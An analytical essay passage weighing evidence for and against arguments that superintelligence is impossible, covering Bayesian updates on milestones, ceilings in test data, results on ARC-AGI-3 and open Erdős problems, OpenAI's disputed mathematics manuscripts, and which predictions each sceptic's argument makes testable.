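But sceptics disagree about the obstacle, and a milestone usually counts against only one of their arguments. Suppose the remaining 0.31 consists of 0.10 for the view that machines can't cope with new situations and 0.21 for other obstacles, such as cost. A machine then copes well with new situations. Someone who thinks the obstacle is cost had no reason to doubt that one would, so the milestone is eight times as likely on that view as on the first, just as it is if superintelligence is possible. The probability of the first view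 falls from 0.10 to 0.01, but the probability that superintelligence is possible rises only from 0.69 to 0.76, and the probability of the other obstacles rises from 0.21 to 0.23.

A machine's failure to reach a milestone is strong evidence against the possibility of superintelligence only if believers had expected it to succeed. If believers had given it an 80 per cent chance of success and sceptics 10 per cent, failure would lower the probability that the believers are right from 0.69 to 0.33. If they had given it 8 and 1 per cent, success would be just as strong evidence for the believers as before, but failure would lower that probability only to 0.67. A test that nobody expected machines to pass yet can therefore provide strong evidence against the sceptics, but only weak evidence against the believers.

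### How a limit would look in data

Suppose progress in AI stopped for ten years. The cause could be a limit set by physics or mathematics, a method that could not be improved further, or a shortage of money. A graph of ability against time would be flat in all three cases, so telling them apart would require other measurements.

| Measurement | Limit | Stalled method | Lack of funds |
|---|---|---|---|
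| Ability over time | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Gain from ten times the computation | Shrinks towards zero with every method | Shrinks towards zero with one method | Still worthwhile, but nobody pays for it |
| Effect of a new method | Stops at the same level | Progress resumes | Helps if it is cheaper |

Communications engineers have encountered both a real limit and a false one. In 1948 Claude Shannon calculated the highest rate at which anyone can send data reliably over a noisy channel. For decades the codes in use fell well short of it, and many engineers regarded a lower figure, the "cutoff rate", as the practical limit. In 1993 Claude Berrou and colleagues presented turbo codes, which beat the cutoff rate and so showed that it had been a limit only of the methods known until then. Turbo codes needed only about 12 per cent more signal power than the minimum Shannon's limit allows. Other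 codes have since come even closer to Shannon's limit, but none has passed it.

Nobody has calculated a figure like Shannon's for intelligence, so evidence of a ceiling would have to come from test results, and a few results are not enough. Suppose a system scores 70, 80 and 85 on a test as its developers raise the computation tenfold each time. The second gain is half the first, and if the gains keep halving, the score will level off at 90. But if the third score is two points too low and should have been 87, the gains shrink by only 30 per cent each time, and the same calculation puts the ceiling at 103, above the test's maximum score.

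Even a score of zero can have a trivial cause. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes a small open model that in 2024 solved almost none of the software problems in SWE-bench. The model kept miscopying function names. Matching each wrong name to the nearest real one raised the score to 7 per cent, and fixing commands that the model had failed to close raised it to 14. Further repairs of this sort brought it to 24 per cent, about the same as the much larger GPT-4o. Much of the apparent lack of ability came from clerical errors.

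A shortage of money is usually easier to recognise, because the earlier achievement can still be repeated. Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972 and nobody did in the next 50 years, but engineers did not doubt that another expedition could get there if a government paid for it.

### New tests and what machines have done on them

Landgrebe and Smith, who distrust existing benchmarks, predict that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests that developers can't train on or optimise for. Their reason is that machines can't cope with sequences of tokens "absent from their training material".

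They also doubt that anyone can design a test of this reliability that won't become a target too, which weakens the prediction. A failure would support their argument, but a pass would not count against it, because they could say that the machine's developers had found a way to optimise for the test.

ARC-AGI-3 is close to the kind of test they have in mind. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, keeps the scored environments private. When it released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, as ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

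Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. ARC Prize obtained the lower score with a standard harness that treats every company's model alike, and the higher one with features OpenAI had designed to manage what information its model retains during a long game. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models. The higher one suggests that most of the remaining failures came from the software around the model, as with Dettmers's small model, rather than from a permanent limit in the model itself. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and a set of small games is far narrower than the open, changing surroundings that Landgrebe and Smith write about.

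#### Open problems in mathematics

Developers can't have trained a model on the answer to an unsolved problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark based on this idea. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that he considered difficult and important. A machine has to prove or disprove each statement in the proof-checking language Lean.

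Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, for five models. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. For two of those, only one of three attempts succeeded, so a single failure is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. None of the 172 attempts on the remaining problems succeeded, and all the attempts, including the benchmark run, cost more than $220,000 in total. Epoch AI concluded that such breakthroughs were "real but still fairly uncommon".

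Two months later, by 29 October, people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. Medical statisticians sometimes test an estimate of how many patients are cured by repeating it after a longer follow-up. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) mentions a study that did this for six cancer trials. Here, anyone who assumed in September that machines could never solve the problems left over from the first run would have put the share beyond machines at 97 per cent. At the end of October, 75 per cent of the problems were still unsolved by anyone, and that share could also fall with more time.

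Requiring proofs in Lean makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. OpenAI's model solved an earlier Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a known result that nobody had yet written in Lean. Some failures may therefore come from translating a proof rather than finding one. On the other hand, mathematics suits machines unusually well, because the rules never change and a computer can check the answer. Landgrebe and Smith could accept every one of these proofs and still expect machines to fail in a hospital or a negotiation. But they couldn't easily keep the reason they gave, because a proof of an open problem is a sequence of tokens that wasn't in any model's training data.

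#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The release that solved so many Erdős problems appeared on 6 October 2026 and contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, largely the work of an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

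About 42 per cent of the main results have a proof checked by computer in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Even a Lean proof establishes only that the formal statement is true. Someone still has to check that the statement matches the claim in the manuscript and that the result matters.

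Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. The list would show how reliable the model is. If it solved 372 of 3,000 problems, its success rate was about 12 per cent, but if it attempted 10,000, the rate was less than 4 per cent. Several mathematicians suspect that the model also chose some of the questions, because they were so specialised. If it did, it may have picked ones it could answer. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked about this.

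Costs are just as hard to compare. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier OpenAI release, estimates that the tokens needed to solve all ten problems would cost about $2,000. Epoch AI spent over 100 times as much on five, but its total included every failed attempt. OpenAI's estimate covers only problems selected after they were solved, so it can't show what it would cost to solve a problem picked in advance.

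The most famous claim is also in dispute. In September OpenAI announced that the same model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. According to Mint, the model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were also working on the problem, allege that the company had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. The dispute affects how much of the proof can be credited to the model, not whether the proof is correct.

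Even after allowing generously for errors and selection, these results are strong evidence that machines can do more than repeat what is in their training data. They are much weaker evidence about superintelligence as a whole, which requires the same superiority in fields where computers can't check the answers.

#### Research without an answer key

Results are weaker where success depends on judgement. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both sets of results. A repeat of one case with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

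Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and the judges were comparing the agents' work with their own. Still, the result fits the view that machines are good at carrying out research but poor at deciding what is worth concluding. Naam reads OpenAI's tests on real research tasks as showing flat performance, which would also fit that view.

Neither finding shows whether AI has reached a limit or only one method has stalled. Telling the two apart would require giving newer models and different designs the same kind of task, with more computation each time, and checking whether they all stopped at the same level. ARC-AGI-3 scores were also close to zero in March, but by July they had risen enough to show that this was not a limit.

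### What each argument forbids

An argument that superintelligence is impossible is easier to test if it also rules out something that could happen sooner. The table gives the nearest test for each of the main arguments and the results up to November 2026.

| Argument | What it forbids | Nearest test | Result so far | What would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose: Gödel's theorem | A machine that can do all the mathematics people can | Proofs of open problems | Many successes, which the argument allows | *For:* evidence that neurons use physics no computer can simulate. *Against:* a simulated brain that is as good at mathematics as the original |
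| Landgrebe and Smith: no adequate model | A machine that copes with new situations as people do | Unseen, renewed tests | Rapid gains in games and mathematics, poor results in open-ended research | *For:* scores that collapse at each renewal, whatever the method. *Against:* steady success in changing, real surroundings |
| Van Rooij and colleagues: intractable learning | Affordable learning of human-like behaviour in every domain | How the cost of learning grows as situations become more complex | No test that fits the theorem | *For:* exponential growth with every method. *Against:* slow growth over a wide range of domains |
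| Dettmers: hardware | Large gains from scaling after about 2027 | Scores of larger training runs | Still rising in September 2026 | *For:* flat scores despite much more computation. *Against:* continued gains from scaling in 2028 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: little room above people | A clear lead over trained people at forecasting, or at persuading people against their own interests | Tournaments and persuasion experiments | About level at forecasting, ahead at persuasion on policy | *For:* years without a lead while machines improve elsewhere. *Against:* a large and lasting lead |
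| Deutsch: universal explainers | An idea that people could never understand | Machine proofs that experts can't follow | Some are hard to read | *For:* people eventually explain them all. *Against:* nothing decisive, since people may just need more time |

Dettmers runs the greatest risk of being proved wrong, because his prediction has a date. In December 2025 he predicted that scaling would bring gains for only one or two more years, and he expected improvements in how companies connect chips into large systems to run out in 2026 or 2027. If larger training runs in 2028 still bring gains as big as those of 2025, he was wrong. If progress continues only because of better software, he was right about scaling but wrong that software had little room left to improve. If progress stops on schedule, that will show that one way of building AI has become too expensive. That would be a good reason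 to expect a long delay, but by the table of limits above, other methods would also have to fail at the same point before anyone could call it "never".

Narayanan and Kapoor also make two predictions that others can check within a few years. Their claim about forecasting is the better test, because tournaments compare people and machines on the same questions, and the outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion of machines.

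The other arguments are much harder to refute. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues doesn't specify how large a task must be before learning fails, so a machine could pass every test anyone has thought of and still be what they call a "decoy". Landgrebe and Smith can likewise describe each success as another partial model. Lucas accepts that machines could outdo people in nearly everything, so even a superintelligence might not refute him. A machine has now passed a version of the Turing test, and Floridi names no other task that machines must fail at before superintelligence arrives.

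An impossibility argument can be correct even if it rules out nothing short of the final result. Wantzel proved that nobody can trisect every angle with compass and straightedge without predicting how close people would come. He didn't need to, because every step was mathematical. But the arguments against superintelligence also depend on premises about the world, such as the claim that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the patterns in a theorem, or that no partial model is good enough. Those premises need support from observation. If defenders of the arguments don't say which observations would count against the premises, the growing list of things machines can do will neither confirm nor refute the arguments.

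Believers also have a duty to say what evidence would count against their view. No observation could refute "superintelligence is possible", and "superintelligence by 2030" can't be refuted until 2030 is over. A believer who wants an earlier test can name results that should come first, such as AI-run research that the original authors accept, and say by when. If those dates pass without the results, the believer should give less weight to "soon" and move more of that weight to "late" than to "never".
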